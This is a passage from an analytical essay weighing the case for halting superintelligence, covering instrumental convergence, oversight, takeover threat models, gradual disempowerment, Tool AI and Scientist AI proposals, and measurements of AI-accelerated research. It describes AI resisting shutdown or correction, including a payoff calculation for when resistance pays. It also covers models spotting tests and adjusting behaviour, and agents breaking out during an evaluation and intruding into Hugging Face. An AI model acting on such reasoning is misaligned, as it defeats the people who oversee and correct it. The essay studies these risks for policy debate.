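The behavior of current models is also evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how much it matters that current models, in Patel's words, "seem to be pretty nice". Erdil is less worried. Every day people give models requests that no developer foresaw, and the models mostly do what the person wanted. If training produced aims as alien as a taste for sucralose would be to natural selection, more of those requests should have bizarre results.

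That counts against the extreme form of premise 1, but less against the possibility that a model behaves well only while it benefits from doing so. An assistant answering a question about tax has nothing to gain by resisting its users, so its good conduct is poor evidence about a system that could gain a great deal. Tests can set up situations in which a model would gain by misbehaving, but *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning in Toronto that models can tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour.

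Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has elsewhere put probabilities on the steps of a similar argument, objects to the book mainly on the grounds that an AI with alien aims need not be dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with strange motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Developers would then need to make the AI reliably obedient in those situations, which they must still work out how to do but which is much easier than giving it a perfect copy of human values.

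### Premise 2: almost any aim favours keeping power

A research agent cannot finish its project if somebody switches it off, and it will probably finish sooner with more money and computers. The same is true of most other projects. Instrumental convergence, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the thesis that agents with very different aims would therefore seek many of the same means, including survival, resources and freedom from interference.

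Yudkowsky and Soares add that training AI to succeed produces the persistence that makes this dangerous. A chess engine behaves as if it wants to protect its queen because engines that do so win more often, though nobody programmed that desire into it. They expect the danger to come from AI pursuing other goals, not from hatred of people. Similarly, people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, even though most of them wish orangutans well. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, gives a more technical argument for the same conclusion. A system that seizes control of the mechanism that scores it can give itself the highest score for as long as it keeps that control, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

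Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version of their reasoning, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine outcomes open. If each of the ten outcomes has a random value, the best has a 9/10 chance of being among those nine, so 90% of randomly chosen aims favour staying on. With 999 outcomes open, the share is 99.9%.

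Philosophers have since questioned how much this proves. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from an agent with random desires and asks what decision theory implies about its choices. He finds that it tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and keep its options open. He does not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support the case for catastrophe weakly at best. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the tendency to keep present desires. They argue that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals from change, because an agent that drops a goal has not failed to pursue any goal it still has.

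Both papers concern what follows from rationality alone. A trained model might resist changes to its aims because training happened to reward persistence, whether or not rationality requires it to resist. The papers do show that nobody can establish premise 2 without empirical evidence. Developers also try to train models to do a limited job by permitted means and to stop on request, rather than drawing aims at random, and an aim like that gives a model much less reason to resist.

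An agent's incentive to resist correction depends on its capability. Outcomes can be scored by how well they serve the agent's aim, with 0 for resisting and failing, 1 for resisting and succeeding, and *c*, somewhere in between, for accepting correction. If resistance succeeds with probability *p*, it is the better bet only when *p* is greater than *c*. An agent with a *c* of 0.9, whose aim nearly matches what its developers want, does better to cooperate until its chance of successful resistance passes 90%. Beyond that point it does better to resist, even though its aim has not changed.

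Most agents with roughly the right aims would have no reason to rebel while they are weak, which fits the good behaviour that people see today. But an agent that would resist later would also be expected to behave well now, so this behaviour is consistent with both sides' views. Only an agent that loses nothing by accepting correction, or that puts great weight on not overriding people, stays safe at every level of capability. Whether training can produce such an agent is an open empirical question.

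### Premise 3: a more capable system could get round its overseers

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people do, copy itself in minutes and use technologies nobody has imagined yet. They can't say how it would win, but when a strong chess engine plays a human champion, everyone can predict the result without being able to predict the engine's moves. They think even an AI at the level of a moderately gifted human genius would be enough to win, because it could run as many coordinated copies that never sleep.

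AI can also go quickly from human level to far beyond it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the argument by members of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, gives the example of Go programs, which went within a year from never having beaten the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing to the best. Hinton compares human oversight of an AI far beyond human level to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

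Christiano's account involves less exotic technology and more politics. An AI working against a company or government could recruit human allies, or set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whom to believe. Christiano said it would be unclear to someone on the street whether the trouble came from AI or from "a government abusing AI or tech companies abusing AI".

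Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed reply. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under the control of people and institutions. They think the usual idea of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power. People get their power from tools, knowledge and organisations as well as from their brains, which have barely changed in tens of thousands of years. People can use AI as another tool, and an AI can do only what its access allows.

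Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust examples from games. In chess or Go, the rules are fixed, all the information is on the board, and a computer can practise millions of times. But the outcomes of elections and wars depend heavily on chance, so AI may have little room to do better than well-equipped human experts. They expected AI to gain no large advantage over trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because researchers can test them well before superintelligence exists.

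If power depends on access, people have many ways to control even a system whose aims they don't trust. They can give it only the permissions a task requires, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, as banks and power stations already do with fallible staff and software. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicted that most human work would eventually consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it.

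Kraus makes a similar point about the story at the centre of the book, in which an AI named Sable escapes, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. People could make each obstacle that Sable overcomes harder to get past. AI companies could guard their weights better, biology laboratories could check what they are making, and cheap language models could read everything a more capable model writes. By the time a superintelligence exists, it might also face billions of other capable AI agents, not all of them on its side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents loyal either, and that the agents might join forces and leave people out. Kraus answers that alignment would not have to be perfect to prevent that.

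Restricted access is hard to rely on because companies have strong reasons to grant more of it. An agent that must ask permission for every step is slow and expensive. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) accuses the leading companies of making their systems as autonomous as possible and cutting people out of AI development. An AI that does AI research already works on the computers that will train its successor, so it would not need to break into them. Patel's summary of the November interview, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), also includes the claim that people could have little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

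Hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers have largely treated such cases as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community. On their general view of power, the agents' access to the internet matters as much as their goal of finding out how they were being graded. This diagnosis seems right, but it makes human control depend on companies choosing to limit access, and OpenAI, one of the best-funded companies in the world, failed to do so here.

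### Premise 4: no second try

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and learning from the failures. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think this method would not work for superintelligence, because of what they call "the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its aims, so people can study and fix its failures. After the gap, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

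Space probes have the same difficulty. In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing the lander's antenna, and the engineers never made contact again. Remote updates had made the lander much easier to repair, until a fault damaged the means of sending them. AI developers also rely on retraining to repair their models, and they would lose that ability if a model could prevent its own retraining.

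The argument depends only on the claim that experiments on weaker systems don't teach us enough about stronger ones. Critics sometimes take this premise to mean that the experiments teach us nothing about them, which would be absurd. The dispute is about how far the experiments' findings apply to stronger systems.

Kraus doubts that there is such a clean break. If capabilities grow in small steps, each generation of AI will closely resemble the one before, and methods that worked on the last generation have a good chance of working on the next. Each generation can also help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume a sudden jump, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. But small steps help only if people have time to learn from each one. Christiano describes a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, which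 might be too little time to notice, understand and fix a failure. So the premise depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

The AI might also hold back because it would not get a second try. If it were unsure of winning, an attempt could expose it and put people on their guard. By the earlier calculation, rebelling at a *p* of 60% makes sense only for an agent that expects little from cooperation. Some misaligned systems should therefore act too early and fail, which would warn people.

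In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would give no warning, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI, and people would draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a plague, companies might say they needed to hurry to build an AI that could defend against plagues. Kraus thinks this is too pessimistic about how governments respond to shocks. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic helped make slowing down a mainstream demand, as the book's critics could reasonably have predicted, but the companies kept training more capable models.

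Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that if some AI is bound to cause a disaster (they suggest at least 10,000 deaths), and more powerful systems cause worse ones, then safety measures that only postpone the first disaster make it worse. They imagine a rock climber four feet off the ground who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall from higher, and a decent onlooker should refuse. They consider the reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, but doubt that it could, because safety measures depend on fallible people and machines, and near-perfect reliability is far harder to reach than the ability to do damage.

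The paradox assumes that disaster is certain, which is much of what the argument for a halt is supposed to establish. It also assumes that the climber keeps climbing. If she can come down, the onlooker should tell her to, and the chalk does no harm in the meantime. So people who accept the reasoning have a better case for a halt than for giving up on safety work. The paper identifies a real danger in fixes that hide small faults without removing their cause. Developers would then learn less from each generation of AI and first encounter the fault in a more powerful one.

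### Premise 5: no known method closes the gap

This is the least disputed premise, at least as a description of the present. Bengio writes that nobody knows how to make superintelligence behave as its developers intend. Miotti argues for a prohibition because, he claims, no technical solution is in sight. Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

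Several methods of controlling an AI may together have a good chance of success even if none has better than even odds on its own. If developers had three methods, each with a 40% chance of working, and needed only one to work, their overall chance would be 78% if the methods failed independently. If the methods could only fail together, for instance because a model could recognise every test that people devised, the chance would still be 40%. A set of methods is therefore much more likely to include one that works if the methods depend on different assumptions about the model.

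Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, lays out a possible route in four steps. Developers would first make sure that an AI follows instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue. Next they would make sure that it is not faking obedience to mislead them. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could justifiably expect it to obey in dangerous ones too. Last, they would give it instructions that rule out going rogue. The plan is also a reply to premise 4, because it treats the jump across the gap as something researchers can study beforehand. The second and third steps are still research problems, so the plan is only an outline of a solution.

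Many people hope that AI will do most of this research. According to Patel's summary, Christiano also hopes that AI systems will solve the problem during the same burst of progress that creates it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find the solution would already be too capable to trust. They grant that AI could help with interpretability, but say that "being able to see problems is not the same as being able to ...". They also claim that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right.

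Kraus calls this last claim rather bold, and as a general rule it is. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and an AI might contribute useful ideas without being able to take over the world. But alignment methods are hard to check. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, whereas the real test of an alignment method is how a superintelligence behaves when it could get away with misbehaving. Until someone has a convincing way to check a method without running that test, AI will help less with alignment than it does with mathematics.

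### Which observations would change the argument

All five premises are at least partly empirical, so people who disagree about them could say in advance what would change their minds.

| Premise | Which part is empirical | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | Which aims training tends to produce; that several aims can earn the same score is a point of logic | More capable models exploit more of their graders' mistakes, even after developers fix the known ones | Models stick to the intended task in unfamiliar settings where cheating would pay |
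| 2. Power | Whether trained models seek power; what an ideally rational agent would do is a question for philosophy | Models with harmless tasks resist shutdown, and do so more often as they improve | Capable agents on long tasks accept shutdown and retraining even when they could avoid them |
| 3. Overseers | How far ability makes up for a lack of access, and how much access people grant | Strong models regularly slip past weaker monitors in controlled trials | Weaker monitors and tight permissions keep stopping much stronger models |
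| 4. One try | How well safety methods carry over; a successful takeover rules out a second try by definition | Methods that worked on one generation suddenly fail on the next | The same methods keep working through many generations of steady improvement |
| 5. Methods | All of it, and the answer can change from year to year | Years of well-funded work produce nothing that independent experts can verify | A method repeatedly and correctly predicts how much stronger models will behave |

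Some of these observations are stronger evidence than others. Resisting shutdown in a test is fairly direct evidence of a fault, but a model that accepts shutdown may be safe or may have recognised the test. Every observation made before the gap also comes from a system too weak to take over, so even after a long run of good results, researchers can only extrapolate to systems that could.

### A permanent halt or a conditional one

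Premise 5 is about what people know now. If it became false, the argument would no longer support a halt, even if the other four premises remained true. Justifying a permanent cap would require showing that no method of control could ever work, and those four premises do not show that. Even Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Bengio says that a way to control superintelligence may exist and calls for a massive effort to find it.

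A conditional halt could still last a very long time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones, nobody will know when the condition has been met. Their halt would then end only after people became much better at judging solutions, which may take far longer than finding a good one. Anyone who proposes a conditional halt based on this argument should therefore say what evidence would end it.

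Christiano's condition is easier to check. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their models and methods from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate that this would take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve. He argues that companies may later need to slow down in the middle of very rapid progress, and that with weak security a rival could steal their work and carry on. Governments would then have to choose between continuing development that they thought dangerous and watching an adversary do it. Better security would allow a company that saw its models going wrong to stop, but it would not make superintelligence controllable. Christiano's pause could therefore end with premise 5 still true and a second, harder decision left to make.

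## Objections to surpassing humans that do not depend on losing control

Some critics would oppose building superintelligence even if researchers solved the control problem and it did whatever its owners told it to do. They fear that governments and companies would stop serving people they no longer needed, or that a few owners could rule everybody else. They also doubt that people could check the machines' work, and point out that most of humanity never agreed to the project. Better alignment research would not answer these objections, so the case for permanently capping AI at human ability depends largely on them.

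### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed. AI that did the same work for less money would end it.

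People would lose economic influence first. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People earn money by working, and companies make what those people want to buy. If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

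Culture could drift too. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and even other companies' models could slip into the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and cultural drift is the weakest step in the argument if AI is obedient, because people could ask for a better culture. But they might not, since many already choose entertainment that they later regret.

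The most important step in the argument is that states may do less for citizens they don't need. Rulers have often extended schooling and political rights because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less. They can leave people untaxed, which weakens public engagement in politics, and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Taxes on AI companies might have the same effect as oil revenue. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its oil revenue, but it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and staff its army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens.

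Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to repair a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, would only shift the burden, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its owner's instructions, because competition among the owners could still produce an outcome none of them wanted. Obedient AI would make the problem easier, however, since owners who saw that outcome coming could tell their systems to help them negotiate a way to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates that bargain for people among their possible remedies. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that countries that hold back may lose out to those that don't.

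Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, whereas societies notice what is happening to them and people organise. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door while people decide whether to walk through it. The unions that endorsed the call for a prohibition in 2026 were organising in this way.

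This is a good objection to any claim that the decline is inevitable. It is less convincing about the later stages, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People would therefore have to resist while they still have something to withhold. Jedlička does not expect a smooth adjustment either, and suggests that merely expecting superintelligence could cause serious social conflict before it arrives.

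### Few people giving all the orders

Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to act maliciously, but obedient AI would also be useful to someone who did. Bengio warns that even if someone knew how to control superintelligence, no institutions would exist to stop a single person, company or government from abusing it.

Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Suppose a coup requires ten senior officers, each of whom has an 80% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go along is only about 11%. If software that reliably follows orders replaces nine of them, the chance rises to 80%. Automated surveillance could also help a government find and break up protests before they grow. Unlike the risk of losing control, these risks increase as AI follows orders more reliably.

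The risk that AI will concentrate power is a strong argument for keeping people in armies, police forces and ministries, but a weaker one for capping AI's ability, because software could replace a colonel without being cleverer than one. A cap might also concentrate power. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, concedes that his plan to limit computing would give governments a lot of control over how people use it, but he prefers this to a merger of governments and AI companies. Publishing models for anyone to run would spread power more widely, but anyone could then remove their safeguards.

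### Oversight and consent

A finance minister might ask an obedient AI for a tax law that raises more money without hurting the poor, and receive several thousand pages. Nobody in the ministry could tell whether the law does what the minister asked. Kulveit and colleagues expect work like this to become too fast and complex for people to oversee. Officials would still sign the laws, but the AI would in effect have written the policy.

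People already rely on work they cannot judge themselves. A patient who can't check a surgeon's technique can ask another surgeon to do it. With superhuman AI, the second opinion would have to come from another AI. Checking by machine works well in mathematics, where simple software can confirm a proof that no person has understood. No such software exists for tax law, because whether a law is good depends partly on what people want, and people can't tell whether they want a law they don't understand.

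The objection that the public has not consented to superintelligence would apply even if oversight worked. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, repeats its demand for public consent in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for a defence think tank. Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne complains that AI scientists can offer no such reassurance. But the physicists did not ask the public either, and people who object on grounds of consent would find that troubling even though the calculation was right.

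Those who demand public consent for superintelligence need to say how it differs from the steam engine and the internet, which were built without asking the public. The best answer is that building it might be impossible to reverse and nobody could opt out. A person can live without a smartphone, with some inconvenience, but could not live outside an economy and a legal system that machines run. For this reason, Aguirre argues that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build it.

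It is unclear how humanity could consent to superintelligence, since there is no world referendum and many governments do not speak for their people. The need for consent also cannot justify a permanent cap on AI capabilities, because if a large majority of the world wanted superintelligence, the cap would override them.

### What advocates would build instead

Aguirre, who speaks for the Future of Life Institute but wrote *Keep the Future Human* in his own name, would close the "gates" to AI that combines three properties: high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level or better intelligence. Each is acceptable alone. AlphaFold, the protein model, far exceeds people at one task but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI, and his rules tighten as the properties accumulate:

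- A system that is strong in one property needs no permission for training.
- With two, the developer must register it, pass independent audits and make a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level.
- With all three, the developer needs approval before training starts, and must guarantee that people can control the result and switch it off.
- Anything that takes more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, or runs faster than 10²⁰ a second, is forbidden until countries agree to raise the limit.

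The training limit is about 50 times the estimated total for GPT-4. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Aguirre does not propose a permanent cap either. He would let people go further if they had strong safety guarantees and had agreed to it after a worldwide discussion. However, some existing systems may already be over the line. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 probably had all three properties, so enforcing the line now would mean withdrawing existing systems or proving them safe.

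Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would limit an AI's goals and actions rather than its intelligence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. They argue that AI needs all three to cause a loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would have no limit on its intelligence, but it would have no goals and its only action would be to estimate probabilities. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, compares it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) to a scientist who reports the best explanation of the evidence and has no stake in what happens next.

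The Scientist AI design gives a theory more weight if it fits the data well and is simple to state, then averages the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories about a drug get equal weight, and one implies that the drug is harmless while the other implies a 40% chance of serious harm. The system should report a 20% chance, whereas an ordinary network might settle on the first theory and report zero. During training, the system would distinguish between someone claiming something and the claim being true, so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training would never reward an answer for its effects on the world. Developers could then use the system to vet other AI by blocking any action whose predicted chance of harm was too high.

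*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, such training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training would push it to do so. The paper states what the system for labelling claims must achieve but does not yet give an algorithm for it. The proof also does not cover larger systems built around the predictor, which is a serious gap because a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and have a simple program carry out the answers. A blog post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the design would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents.

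Even if it worked perfectly, Scientist AI would do little about disempowerment or tyranny. A dictator could use an honest, superhuman forecast of which protests were likely to spread, and the proof does not cover deliberate misuse. Aguirre's proposal comes closer to addressing these problems because it aims to stop AI from replacing people wholesale.

### Why "human level" is hard to define

Aguirre himself finds the phrase "human level" nearly useless, although a cap at that level sounds simpler than either plan. People differ enormously, so no task has a single human level. AI is also far better at some tasks than at others.

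The mathematical results of 2026 are the clearest example. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s that Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity derived from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. As recently as March 2025, Aguirre listed creative problem-solving among AI's weaknesses. Robotics has improved more slowly. In 2024, Bengio described it as lagging well behind AI's more intellectual abilities.

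If the cap banned AI from beating people at any task, it would outlaw pocket calculators. If it applied only once AI beat the best experts at everything, a single remaining weakness would keep a system legal, however dangerous its other abilities were. Bengio thinks that matching the best people at AI research alone could be enough for disaster, since a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies. A hundred thousand copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as 420,000 people on a 40-hour week. No human organisation could keep up with them, even if each copy were no better than a good human researcher.

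The bigger difficulty is that most of the objections above apply even if AI never surpasses humans. An employer has reason to replace a worker once a machine does the job equally well for less. A cap at human level would therefore still allow the substitution that Kulveit and colleagues fear. To prevent it, the cap would have to be below human level, low enough that only people could do a large share of valuable work. Aguirre expects heavy job losses even under the limits he proposes, and wants some form of basic income or shared assets to soften them.

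Limits on particular properties are easier to define than a limit on overall ability, but each has its own weakness.

| Limit on | What developers could still build | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Powerful systems that advise people | People keep making the decisions | A short program can turn advice into action, and busy officials may approve everything |
| Generality | Specialists far better than any person | Most jobs still need people | Some narrow jobs, such as driving, take broad knowledge, and developers can combine specialists |
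| Compute | Anything below a set amount of calculation | Regulators can measure it | Better methods get more ability from the same amount |

The last weakness could become severe within a few years. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate for five years, a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what would have taken nearly 100 times as many five years earlier. To keep ability where it was, regulators would have to lower the limit to about 10²⁵, roughly half of what GPT-4 used. Compute is therefore most useful as a backstop and for enforcement. A limit on autonomy is a more direct way to keep people in charge of decisions, though someone would have to make sure that human approval was more than a formality.

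### What a cap would cost

Aguirre argues that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from superintelligence. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so much of medical AI could continue. He admits that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost", which would include the life-years lost to delay.

The downside of a cap depends on which property it restricts. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from a research idea to a finished paper by itself, and one of the system's papers passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop. A strict limit on autonomy would rule out such a system. Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI could help people choose experiments without being an agent, but nobody has shown how much slower research would be if people carried out each step.

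Aguirre also argues that people can still build superintelligence later if it turns out to be worth having, whereas a disaster would be irreversible. This is a good argument for a conditional halt, but it counts against a permanent cap, which would rule out building it later.

Institutions might also adapt, as Jedlička's history suggests. A government could tax AI companies, hold shares in them for the public, and require that judges and soldiers be human. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI through job losses to people who cannot afford to live, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that path, from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. These measures would be less drastic than a cap, and most would be worth having with or without one. The case for a cap is strongest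 if one expects governments to adopt these measures too late, or to drop them once citizens have lost the power to defend them.

### What would count as evidence

Gradual disempowerment should be visible in statistics long before it is complete, most obviously in labour's share of income. If that share fell well below its historical level of about 60% and kept falling while AI spread, the economic part of the process would be under way. Wages are a poorer guide. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for years as machines make the remaining workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising pay in the 2020s would therefore fit both sides' expectations.

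A fall in labour's share of income would not prove that governments respond less to citizens as they come to need them less. Researchers could test that claim by comparing countries that automate at different speeds. If the fastest kept fair elections, tolerated protest and continued to fund schools and hospitals, the case for adaptation would be much stronger. If civil liberties shrank wherever tax revenue moved from wages to AI profits, the comparison with rentier states would look right. Researchers should separately examine the power to use force, especially how many people would have to cooperate before a government could turn its weapons on its own citizens.

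Assessments of oversight should measure how far officials can still overrule automated decisions. The rate at which they do so is ambiguous, because a low rate could mean that the system is nearly always right or that its supervisors have stopped checking. An agency could find out which by inserting known mistakes among the decisions and counting how many its staff catch. It could also switch the system off for a week to see whether people can still do the work. An agency that fails both tests has already lost much of its control, even if the system has never disobeyed an instruction.

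## How fast AI could move past human ability

A falling labour share or a failed oversight test is a useful warning only if people have time to act on it. Governments can wait for better evidence before they consider a halt if AI will take decades to pass the best human experts, but they may not be able to if AI could do so within two years. Most forecasts of a quick transition rely on the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement.

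### How the loop works

Companies make models more capable by using more compute and by finding better algorithms and data, which get more out of the same compute. To find these improvements, researchers think of a change, write code to try it, train a small model with it and, if the result looks good, include the change in the next big training run. An AI model that can do some of these steps helps researchers finish the next model sooner. That model can then do more of the steps, or do them better, to help build its successor.

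This loop does not have to accelerate, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Suppose each generation of AI makes research *s* times as fast, but the next generation takes *d* times as much work as the last. The time between generations then changes by a factor of *d*/*s* each round. The loop accelerates if *s* is larger than *d* and fades if it is smaller. If the first generation takes 12 months:

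- With *s* = 2 and *d* = 1.5, the next three take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. Ten generations fit into 45 months.
- With *s* = 1.5 and *d* = 2, the next three take 16, 21 and 28 months. Fewer than three generations fit into four years.

Taken literally, the accelerating case implies infinitely many generations within 48 months. In reality, the loop would reach physical limits, or discoveries would become so hard that *d* overtook *s*. The dispute is about how capable AI would be by then.

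Experiments complicate this because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A common simplification treats research speed as proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If AI doubles the labour while compute stays fixed, research goes only 1.41 times as fast. With 1.41 in place of 2 in the accelerating example, *s* falls below *d* and each generation takes 6% longer than the last.

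### Measurements from inside Anthropic

The most detailed public figures on how much AI contributes to building AI come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the increase in lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

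Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed would make research only about 1.8 times as fast if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half doesn't speed up. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. But Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out that a strict bottleneck would also have limited the amount of code. If every line needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work took half of everyone's time, engineers could at most have doubled their output. They seem to be doing less other work per line, perhaps because they now code up ideas they would once have dropped.

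Two of Anthropic's tests help separate the ability to carry out research from the ability to choose what research to do. In one, a model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

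For the other test, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

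None of this shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

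If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. If, for example, 60% of earlier progress came from better algorithms and data and the rest from more compute, then doubling total progress without faster compute growth would require algorithms and data to improve 2.7 times as fast. Under the square-root rule, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that the speedup was four to nine times at first and is perhaps ten by now, because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

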